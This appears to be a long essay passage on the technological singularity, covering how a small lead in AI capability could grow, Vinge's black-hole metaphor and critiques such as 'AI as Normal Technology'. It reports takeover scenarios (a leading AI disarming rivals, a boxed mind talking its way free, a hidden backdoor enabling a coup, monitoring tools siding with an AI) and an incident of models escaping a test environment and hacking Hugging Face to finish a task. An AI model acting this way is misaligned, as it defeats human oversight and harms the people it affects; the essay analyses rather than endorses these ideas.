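If capability doubles every six months, an agent with a three-month lead is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³, or 8, times as capable. The ratio stays the same as long as the lead and the doubling time do, so after ten years of monthly doubling the leader would still be eight times as capable.

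The ratio does grow under a different law, in which doubling an AI's capability quadruples its rate of improvement. This law is d*x*/d*t* = *x*², where *x* is capability and *t* is time. With *x* = 1 at *t* = 0, the solution is *x* = 1/(1 − *t*). A rival 0.1 time units behind has a capability of 1/(1.1 − *t*).

| Time | Leader | Rival | Leader ÷ rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
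| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 101 |

The two projects look evenly matched for most of the race, and the leader is only 20 per cent ahead at the halfway point. Then the leader's capability rises sharply while the rival's is still approaching 10.

The leader's capability would rise without limit as *t* approaches 1, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. No real machine could become infinitely capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, lists several limits that an AI might reach first, including those of its hardware, training data and basic design.

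The paper's less familiar point is about what it calls generation time, the time an AI takes to produce an improved AI. In a toy model by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, because the researchers are programs running on the faster computers. These times add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years. But training a model or building a chip can't take zero time. If every round takes at least a day, there can be only finitely many rounds before any given date, and capability stays finite no matter how much each round adds. The equation *x*² doesn't account for this because it treats improvement as continuous.

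A ceiling also limits how long the leader's advantage lasts. Suppose progress in the table stops at a capability of 100. The leader gets there at *t* = 0.99, when it is 11 times as capable as the rival. The rival gets there 0.1 time units later, and they are equal again. So the leader has a large advantage only briefly, and it has to do something permanent before the advantage ends.

Bostrom's own example with two projects works in the same way. One project has a six-month lead. Each needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover and three more to reach a very strong form of superintelligence. When the leader finishes, after a year, the rival is six months past the human level and three months short of the crossover. Without interference, it would catch up in another six months. Bostrom thought the leader could use this time to disable its competitors and establish a singleton.

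Even without growth that heads towards infinity, faster progress could turn a small lead into a large one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers a case in which AI researchers make progress ten times as fast, without otherwise changing the shape of the curve. A three-month lead would then be worth 30 months of progress at the old speed. If capability used to double every six months, the leader would be five doublings ahead, making it 32 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.4 times.

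The meaning of "32 times as capable" is less clear. The same paper notes that steady progress in chess looks linear when measured in Elo points, the usual rating, and exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Measured by odds, a player eight times as strong as another should win eight games for every one lost. Nobody has a similar scale for the ability to take over the world, so these calculations can show how a lead would grow but not when it would become decisive.

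### Keeping the lead secret

A leader whose methods leak out will not stay ahead for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest contribution to Grace's notes that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A 10,000-fold advantage would require a lead of about 13 months if productivity doubled every month, or well over six years if it doubled every six months. But an attacker might not need to outproduce everyone if it could disable their armies or computers.

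In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, accepted Christiano's picture of the future for the sake of argument. In that picture, change resembles the Industrial Revolution but happens 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

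He began with military history, noting that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, he argued, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times faster. The comparisons are rough, and he said he was no historian.

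Kokotajlo also answered the objection that a leader would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Suppose the leading project makes 12 discoveries a month and keeps them secret, its closest rival makes 10 and does the same, and everyone else together publishes 1,000. The leader makes only about 1 per cent of the discoveries, but it can use all the published ones as well as its own. It therefore knows more than anyone else, and its lead over the rival grows by two discoveries a month.

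With these numbers, though, the leader is only 0.2 per cent ahead after a year, with 12,144 discoveries to draw on against the rival's 12,120. The secret discoveries would matter only if they were much more valuable than the published ones or sped up the leader's own research. Kokotajlo expected them to speed up the leader's research, so his answer still relies on the feedback loop.

Leaks could close the gap at any time. Kokotajlo thought, without much confidence, that they would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research sped up, since the same kinds of people and institutions would be involved. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. The analogy is imperfect, because someone who steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium, while a stolen AI model is ready to run on any sufficiently powerful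 computers.

### Rivals and the choice to use a lead

The other projects could also join forces. If the leader is eight times as capable as each of nine equal rivals, and if capability adds up, the nine together are more capable than the leader. Kokotajlo replied that AI research is hard to pool because it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would count as a single project. Counting it that way makes the claim about a single winner easier to defend but less alarming. A coalition of most of the world's governments could be a singleton in Bostrom's sense without resembling an AI that had outwitted everybody. Rivals could also threaten or sabotage the leader before it got too far ahead.

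Even a leader strong enough to dominate the world might decide not to. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thought that it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who advocated launching or threatening a first strike. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and no singleton formed.

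Bostrom argued that an AI would be less likely than human leaders to hold back from seizing power. Human leaders worry about the losses a war would bring and about what would follow a seizure of power. They also worry about one another. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25. Each member therefore has a reason to uphold the existing rules. An AI that is a unified agent has no fellow conspirators to fear, and with a large enough technological lead it might be able to disarm everyone with few losses.

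This comparison assumes that the AI is a single agent, not many copies with separate tasks, and that it wants more than it could get peacefully.

### The same premise on both sides of the race

People who hope to win a race to superintelligence use much of the same argument. Amadori and colleagues contrast the "dominance doctrine", in which the builder stays in charge, with the "extinction doctrine", in which humanity loses control of the machine and probably dies out. Supporters of both doctrines expect rapid progress once AI takes over AI research, resulting in a system powerful enough to overwhelm any opponent. Supporters of a third, the "replacement doctrine", reject this premise and expect AI to do a great deal of human work without allowing one actor to prevail over all the others.

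Amadori and colleagues collected statements from supporters of the dominance doctrine, who expect even a small lead to bring a large advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The AI company Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Its head, Dario Amodei, wrote about turning a temporary lead into a lasting one.

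On this view, the leader would use its better AI to develop weapons. Amadori and colleagues list missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and huge swarms of autonomous drones. The leader could then force every other country to stop its AI programme. Some supporters hope to avoid an attack. In Aschenbrenner's version, the United States waits until it is clearly going to win, then offers China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they accept limits on the spread of superintelligence.

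The work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, shows how close the two doctrines are. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote, compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It also warns that in an all-out attempt to have AI improve itself, "losing control is highly likely and the default". Someone who accepts both statements should expect the winner of an all-out race to lose control to its own AI and end up no better off than its opponents.

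The doctrines therefore recommend opposite policies from nearly the same forecast. Each country has a strong reason to get there first if the winner can control its machine, but a reason to stop, and to want the others to stop, if the winner can't. Supporters of the dominance doctrine can reply that a leader has time to make its AI safe, but a project three months ahead has at most three months to do this before a rival that doesn't pause catches up. The fast growth that would make such a short lead decisive also leaves less time to notice mistakes. If capability doubles every month, a fault that takes two months to find will by then be in a machine four times as capable.

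Even if a superintelligence stays under human control, the country that builds it may not be the one controlling it. Amadori and colleagues describe possible "snap coups", in which whoever controls the superintelligence overthrows the existing political or military authorities. An engineer might prepare for this by hiding a backdoor in the system, and could then become the single agent in control after their country won the race.

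## Why the singularity is compared to a black hole

People who hold singularism's third claim, that nobody can foresee what follows the arrival of a superintelligence, often compare that arrival to a black hole. Vinge introduced the comparison in 1983. The word "singularity" was used in this context before then, and its first known use was not about thinking machines.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

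The source for von Neumann's remark is a sentence in a memoir that his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, the familiar human way of life would be unable to go on. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) quotes the sentence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*.

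Ulam was summarising a conversation from memory. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said that he had rushed the first draft of the memoir to meet a deadline. The phrase may therefore be Ulam's rather than von Neumann's.

Vinge, a fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, first used the word "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference. In January 1983 he published a short column in the magazine *Omni*. He calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reprints the main passage, in which Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time" at the center of a black hole.

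Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that von Neumann's idea differed slightly from his. Both expected a future that people could not know, but von Neumann thought technical progress in general would bring it about, whereas Vinge thought the creation of something smarter than a human would. The difference matters for singularism because ordinary technical progress could make the world unrecognisable without producing anything that might take it over.

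### A character smarter than the author

Vinge met the problem as a writer long before he named it. "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in the United States, appeared in 1966 and was about artificially increased intelligence. According to Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), he proposed a sequel about a human with superhuman intelligence, but the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying nobody could write such a story.

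Campbell had a point. An author can give a character a spaceship without knowing how to build one, but to show the reader a character's brilliant plan, the author has to think of it first.

Vinge had the same difficulty with whole settings as with characters. He liked to write about interstellar empires, but he came to believe that smarter minds would arrive long before any such empire, and he could not describe a world that they ran. In the *Omni* column he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke (2003) about another solution, the "Zones" that limit how far progress can go in the galaxy of his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He had noticed other authors finding ways to keep superhuman minds offstage.

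Classics of Science Fiction calls Campbell's reasoning silly because his magazine had published stories about space travel and atomic bombs before either existed. This is a good reply if an author only has to show what a superintelligence does to the world, since a writer in 1940 could describe a city after an atomic explosion without knowing how to design a bomb. The reply is weaker if the author has to show the superintelligence thinking.

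A novelist also needs much more detail than a forecaster. Someone who can't write the scene in which an AI outwits a government might still have good reasons to expect the government to lose.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument. He presented the essay at a symposium that NASA sponsored, and he began with four routes to superhuman intelligence:

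- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and smarter than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- People become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent themselves.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Of Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence, only the first, building an intelligent computer, is an AI project in the usual sense. He thought the third, linking people closely with computers, would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because human brains already solve the hardest problems. A singularity in his sense could therefore happen without any AI that could take control, if the smarter minds were enhanced people.

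Vinge then argued that progress would speed up, as it had when humans evolved. Animals adapt and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that could run these simulations much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from other animals, and it would create even smarter minds in less time. Vinge expected that people would have to throw away all their previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

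Vinge's singularity is Good's intelligence explosion with a different emphasis. Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered human extinction possible. He also thought nobody could prevent the singularity, because any country that banned an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

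He also did not expect anyone to keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over a few years of their own time, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.

Vinge called a mind that is only faster than a human one "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind. A dog's mind sped up enough to live through a thousand years of experience might still not reach one human insight. The comparison with a black hole, in which the future is hidden from us, requires the strong kind, because a person with enough time could follow the reasoning of a mind that was only faster.

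For thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes largely depend. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of ever more complex machines, and nothing would ever "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall in that decade, but the computing power available for AI kept growing.

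Vinge's essay defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", without mentioning a black hole. He wrote instead of an "opaque wall across the future". He may have earned his place as the leading advocate of absolute unpredictability, but he didn't always claim that the future after the singularity was completely unknowable. In 2001 he called it "in some sense unknowable". In 2003 he told Blaschke that it was "intrinsically unknowable", then said in the same interview that it was "probably" unknown from a human perspective. The essay itself offers analogies, mainly the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

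### What happens at a black hole

A black hole is a region of space where gravity is too strong for anything to escape. It has a centre and an edge, and the comparison with AI uses both.

The singularity is at the centre of a black hole, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that collapsing matter reaches infinite density. Physicists generally take this infinity as a sign that the theory fails there and that a better one would give a different answer.

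The edge is the event horizon. It isn't a solid surface, only the boundary of the region that nothing can leave. For a black hole that doesn't spin and has no electric charge, its radius is

*r* = 2*GM*/*c*²

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the mass of the black hole and *c* is the speed of light. For the mass of the Sun, this comes to about 3 kilometres. For the mass of the Earth, it is about 9 millimetres. The Sun is not a black hole because its mass is spread through a ball roughly 700,000 kilometres in radius.

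Newtonian physics gives the same formula. To escape from a distance *r* without further propulsion, an object needs a speed of √(2*GM*/*r*). Setting that speed equal to the speed of light, *c*, and solving for *r* gives 2*GM*/*c*². An object any closer would have to leave faster than light to escape.

The formula is right, but the older physics behind it gives a misleading picture. In that physics, light sent outwards from just inside the radius would rise and fall back like a ball, so an observer hovering nearby might see it. In general relativity, the light never gets out. Ruffini and Wheeler (1971), in *Introducing the black hole*, explain that time and space are interchanged inside. Moving towards the centre becomes as unavoidable as moving forward in time, for light as well as for rockets. A message to the outside would have to travel faster than light, which nothing can do.

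Ruffini and Wheeler describe a traveller who follows collapsing matter into a black hole. The traveller sees the matter crushed to higher and higher density, and is eventually torn apart because gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of the body than on the farther end. No report of this would ever reach the traveller's friends outside. In a black hole of the Sun's mass, it would all happen within about 15 millionths of a second of crossing the horizon. In the one at the centre of our galaxy, which has the mass of about four million Suns, it could take up to a minute.

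### Mathematics or gravitation

People disagree about whether the technological term "singularity" comes from mathematics or from black holes. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by growing without limit. The computer scientist Amnon Eden argues in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that the technological term appears to come from black holes.

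Walsh's "quibble" is that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one. The function 1/(1 − *t*), which the simple model of a runaway lead in the previous section also produced, has a mathematical singularity at *t* = 1. But many people who predict a technological singularity expect only exponential growth, such as 2^*t*. That curve has a finite value and slope at every moment, and no point on it is special. Walsh adds that even exponential growth depends on the scale of measurement, as in the earlier example of chess ratings.

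Eden is right about Vinge, whose column mentions a black hole. He is probably wrong about von Neumann, to whom he traces the modern term. "Essential singularity" is a standard expression in the study of functions of complex numbers. It means a point where, however close to it one looks, the function comes as near as one likes to every possible value. Von Neumann and Ulam, both mathematicians, would have known the expression well, and "black hole" came into general use only in the late 1960s.

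The word therefore seems to have entered the subject twice. Vinge told *Locus* that he had looked for precursors when he wrote the 1993 essay, and he mentioned Ulam's obituary when describing that search, so von Neumann's remark may not have influenced the earlier *Omni* column.

Walsh's objection is sound against anyone who says that exponential growth produces a mathematical singularity. It does little to weaken Vinge's argument, which was about a limit on understanding. Machines could pass the point where people can follow them even if their intelligence grew slowly and never became infinite.

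### Not seeing in and not getting out

An observer outside a black hole's event horizon can't see in, and one inside can't get out. Writers on AI use the horizon as an image for both, often without saying which one they mean.

Whether a step can be reversed is independent of whether its result can be predicted. Someone who jumps off a cliff can't go back but can foresee the result. Opening a sealed letter is different, because the reader doesn't know what is in it but can put it away again.

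Vinge's 1983 column and the "event horizon" school in Yudkowsky's classification use the comparison to mean that people can't foresee what follows the singularity. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, takes the horizon to be a point of no return, reached when an AI can improve itself without human help. He doubts that anyone has built such a system, since current ones improve particular components under human direction. Eden uses both meanings in one sentence, writing that people can't foresee events after the singularity just as they can't look into a black hole, and then describing the horizon as a point of no return.

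Singularism needs both meanings, but for different claims. Its third claim relies on not being able to see in, while its prediction that a singleton would hold power permanently relies on not being able to get out. That prediction could be correct even if everybody saw it coming. Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the other. For example, showing that nobody can predict a superintelligence's next move would not show that its rule would be permanent.

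### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists can calculate where a simple black hole's horizon is from its mass alone, and so how close a spacecraft may safely go. No formula gives the level of machine intelligence at which prediction fails or humans lose control. Walsh points out that people who treat human intelligence as a tipping point don't say whether they mean the intelligence of the average person or of the smartest human ever. The lack of a formula weakens any claim that humanity has reached the horizon, but it leaves open whether there is one, since a danger can exist without anyone knowing where it is.

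The formula also simplifies the physics. An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will *never* escape, so its position depends on what falls in later. If a huge hollow shell of matter were collapsing inwards, someone floating in the middle would feel nothing unusual but could already be inside the horizon, because any light they sent out would reach the shell too late to escape. Humanity might likewise pass a point of no return on an ordinary day, in which case nobody could know it at the time without knowing what would happen later.

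A traveller who crosses a black hole's horizon does see what is inside. Humanity would be in the same position, because people would live through the arrival of superintelligence, at least for a while, and would find out what it was like. So the comparison supports a limit on what people can know *in advance*, which is weaker than Vinge's claim that the world would pass beyond human understanding. Vinge could answer that people might watch everything a superintelligence did and understand none of it. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the traveller can understand what is inside, though too late to use the knowledge.

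The biggest difficulty with the comparison is that black holes, the least visible objects in the universe, are among the most predictable from outside. Once a black hole has settled down, general relativity describes it completely by its mass, spin and electric charge. If a black hole with the Sun's mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would become dark and cold but stay in the same orbit. Klainerman himself works on proving that black holes are stable, meaning roughly that they settle down again after a small disturbance, and reports a complete proof of well over two thousand pages.

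Being unable to see inside something is therefore a poor reason, on its own, to think that its effects are unpredictable. Physicists can ignore what happens inside a black hole because none of it can influence anything outside. But an AI's hidden reasoning would influence the world through everything the AI did, so being unable to see that reasoning might well make a superintelligence's effects unpredictable, even though the same inference fails for black holes.

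Finally, a black hole's horizon is the same for all outside observers, however intelligent, because the speed of light is what prevents them from seeing in. The obstacle in Vinge's argument is a difference in intelligence, which comes in degrees. A brighter observer, or one with good AI tools, should be able to predict somewhat more, and some questions about a smarter mind should be easier to answer than others. Of all the differences, this one most weakens the claim of absolute unpredictability. It suggests that prediction gets harder gradually as the gap in intelligence grows, and evidence about actual minds is needed to show how hard it gets.

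Some people accept the idea of superintelligence but reject the sharp boundary. Eden found three elements in careful accounts of the singularity: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. He reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the first two but sees no reason to think the step to superintelligence would matter more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier increases in complexity.

### Musk and Altman at the horizon

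Heads of AI companies also use the image, but they place the event horizon at different points. On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk posted on X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." He didn't say how he knew. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’* (2025) explains that by "singularity" he means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. That definition concerns ability, and it doesn't imply that what follows can't be predicted or reversed.

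That June, Altman (2025) went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay is more cautious than that. He wrote that people were using AI tools to build better AI, which he called a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished from an AI that rewrites its own code without help.

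The rest of the essay doesn't fit the black hole comparison. Altman described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back. Such a curve has no boundary to cross. He also made forecasts, which should be impossible for anyone past Vinge's opaque wall. He thought 2026 would probably bring AI systems that could come up with new insights, and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. The first forecast came true. Klainerman recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The broad direction was therefore foreseeable for at least the first year past Altman's horizon.

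In July 2026, Sam Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity," as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He expected it to be "hugely positive". The episode came out on 25 July, and the passage starts about 17 minutes in, according to Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*.

Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to complete a test. Musk, who in February had called a social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity, now wrote, "We are in the Singularity." The analyst Brian Jackson disagreed. He said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that escaping from a test environment was only part of what the word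 meant. The AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. By that standard, no one had yet crossed a point of no return, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

In *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Altman said people in San Francisco were right to think "we are on the eve of the singularity". He was speaking on a podcast from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, released on 6 December. Taken literally, his statements put humanity past the horizon in 2025, inside the singularity in July 2026 and just short of it five months later. Nothing could follow that path around a real black hole. Altman was presumably using the word loosely each time, so his statements are poor evidence of where any boundary lies.

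*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in the same interview, Altman called for limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, so that people can still understand the future and predict it well. He added that things people can't understand may also be harder to control. His proposal takes the danger of not seeing ahead seriously, but it assumes that people can still choose how close to the singularity they go. Even without limits, he didn't expect a total loss of foresight, because the trend seemed certain to him, though he thought the order of coming inventions would probably be very unpredictable. He also doubted that the limits would have to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter.

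## Two rival accounts of how power is won

Someone can expect machines to become far smarter than people and still doubt that a single machine will outwit humanity. Some doubters think power depends mostly on things that intelligence can't supply by itself, such as authority, working institutions and time. Others think control could well pass to machines, but to many of them and without a decisive contest.

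### Capability and power

The best-known case that winning power takes more than intelligence is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then computer scientists at Princeton University. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy profoundly, but through the same slow process as electricity and other earlier general-purpose technologies.

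In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor call intelligence a "slippery" concept. They split it into capability, which is how well a system does the tasks people set it, and power, which is the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as people who lived before farming, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools. On this view, a more capable AI adds to the power of whoever uses it, and it becomes powerful itself only if people let it.

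The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) begins *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* by arguing that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many domains, roughly as singularists define it, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people in the world aren't the most intelligent. So the claim that the more intelligent side wins looks either true by definition or false of the people we know about.

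Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate. Patel accepts that someone could build an AI with a politician's drives and skills. But companies currently make AI smarter by training it on valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that skill at such tasks has much to do with power.

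Yudkowsky answered the older version of this objection by saying that people differ very little from one another compared with how much they differ from chimpanzees. A reader of Patel's essay adds that a group must combine its members' different abilities to reach its goals, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. Thousands of copies of one AI might share a goal from the start, and the right training could give them both a physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill. That would help the copies cooperate, but people would still own the land, run the courts and command the armies. An AI would have to buy these things, steal them, persuade people to give them up or be given them, and the two sides disagree about how hard that would be.

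### Why deployment takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that abilities take a long time to affect the world. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they divide the process into four stages:

1. Developers train a model with a new ability.
2. Companies turn the ability into a product.
3. People learn to use the product.
4. Organisations, and often laws, change to make room for it.

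Each stage has its own speed limits. The last stage can be extremely slow. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

Progress is also slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to test each round of improvements on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

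They therefore think self-improvement matters little. A machine might redesign itself overnight, but the drug trial it needs would still take years. In 2025 they also thought the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, though they conceded in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody builds it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, however careful the others are. A hospital may spend years approving a prediction tool while its doctors type their treatment plans into ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The only adopters that matter much in the group's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation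 and can use their own models immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that adoption figures include a lot of mundane use. The guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. The unprecedented speed at which people took up AI suggests that the barriers are low, but the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy could mean that adoption really is slow, or that the gains come later, once businesses have reorganised.

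Slow adoption would limit how fast people hand control to AI, but it would do much less to stop an AI from taking control. In a May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about human attackers, but the point also applies to a rogue AI. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, doesn't need any hospital to change its procedures before it escapes.

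*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that the earlier paper infers continuity with the past from AI's gradual effects. The reply allows that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI just another tool.

### Humans with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for safety on control. People can audit a system before they release it, monitor it while it runs and give it only the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls can work without a scientific breakthrough, even if the AI doesn't share human values.

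Narayanan and Kapoor also object to comparing an AI with an unaided person. They would compare it with people who have AI tools of their own. A chess engine easily beats any human player because chess rewards huge amounts of calculation, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like that. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple software at forecasting elections, where they think chance accounts for most of the remaining error. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

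Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's reply, objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savannah brought humans to the limit of what is possible in either skill. He added that past experts who looked unbeatable usually lost their place to someone with more talent or better methods. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their AI as Normal Technology guide that they don't think biology fixes human ability. They argued that human forecasters would use an AI that improved forecasting, so they would improve too.

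This is a good answer as long as the tools are loyal and the people contribute something. A chess player who copies every move from an engine plays as well as the engine, but the engine is choosing the moves. And if people guard a dangerous AI with tools built from the same model, the tools may side with the AI. The AI Futures Project compares this with espionage. Ordinary computer security assumes that a spam filter isn't working against its user. A spy agency can't assume that about its own staff, so it has to guard against disloyal employees as well as stolen passwords.

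### Kelly's doubts about superhuman AI

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, went further in a 2017 essay. He thought that people who expected a superhuman AI soon were relying on assumptions with little evidence, and he countered with five "heresies." The first is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The second is that human minds aren't general-purpose and artificial ones won't be either. He also argued that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials, that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, and that progress requires more than intelligence.

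The first heresy repeats the objection that intelligence has no single scale. The AI Futures Project's answer draws on a partly joking 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is bigger than both a person and a long thin snake, even though size has several dimensions and nobody can say which of those two is bigger. Similarly, Mozart was cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no fact about whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

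The second heresy looks much weaker now that programmers, lawyers and doctors all use the same general models. The cost argument matters only if a dangerous AI has to think like a human, which singularists don't claim. Their view requires only that the limit on intelligence be well above the human level, and Kelly gave no strong reason to put it lower.

Kelly's last heresy is the most serious. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that more thinking is enough to solve hard problems. He argued that no machine, however clever, could read the results of past nuclear experiments and produce a working fusion reactor in a day, because somebody has to build things and test them. Singularists reply that a smarter experimenter needs fewer experiments. That is surely true to some extent, but how many fewer depends on the problem.

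### Culture and the collective brain

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued that people dominate other animals because they learn from one another, not because each person is so clever. On his account, useful knowledge builds up over generations until a group knows far more than any member could work out alone.

His examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in central Australia. The Yandruwandha people ate the spore cases of a fern called nardoo, which is poisonous unless carefully prepared. The explorers ate it too. They had large human brains but didn't know the full procedure, and they grew weaker even when they ate their fill. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him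 in.

Henrich also used an imaginary case to show why connections can matter more than brilliance. In a tribe of Geniuses, each person has a 10 per cent chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, and has one friend to learn from. In a tribe of Butterflies, each person has only a 0.1 per cent chance but has ten friends. An attempt to learn from a friend who has the invention works half the time. If *p* is the share of Geniuses who end up with it, then

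*p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*

because a Genius either invents it or, failing that, may learn it from the friend. This gives a *p* of about 18 per cent. The same calculation for the Butterflies gives 99.9 per cent. The Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive, and most of them go without.

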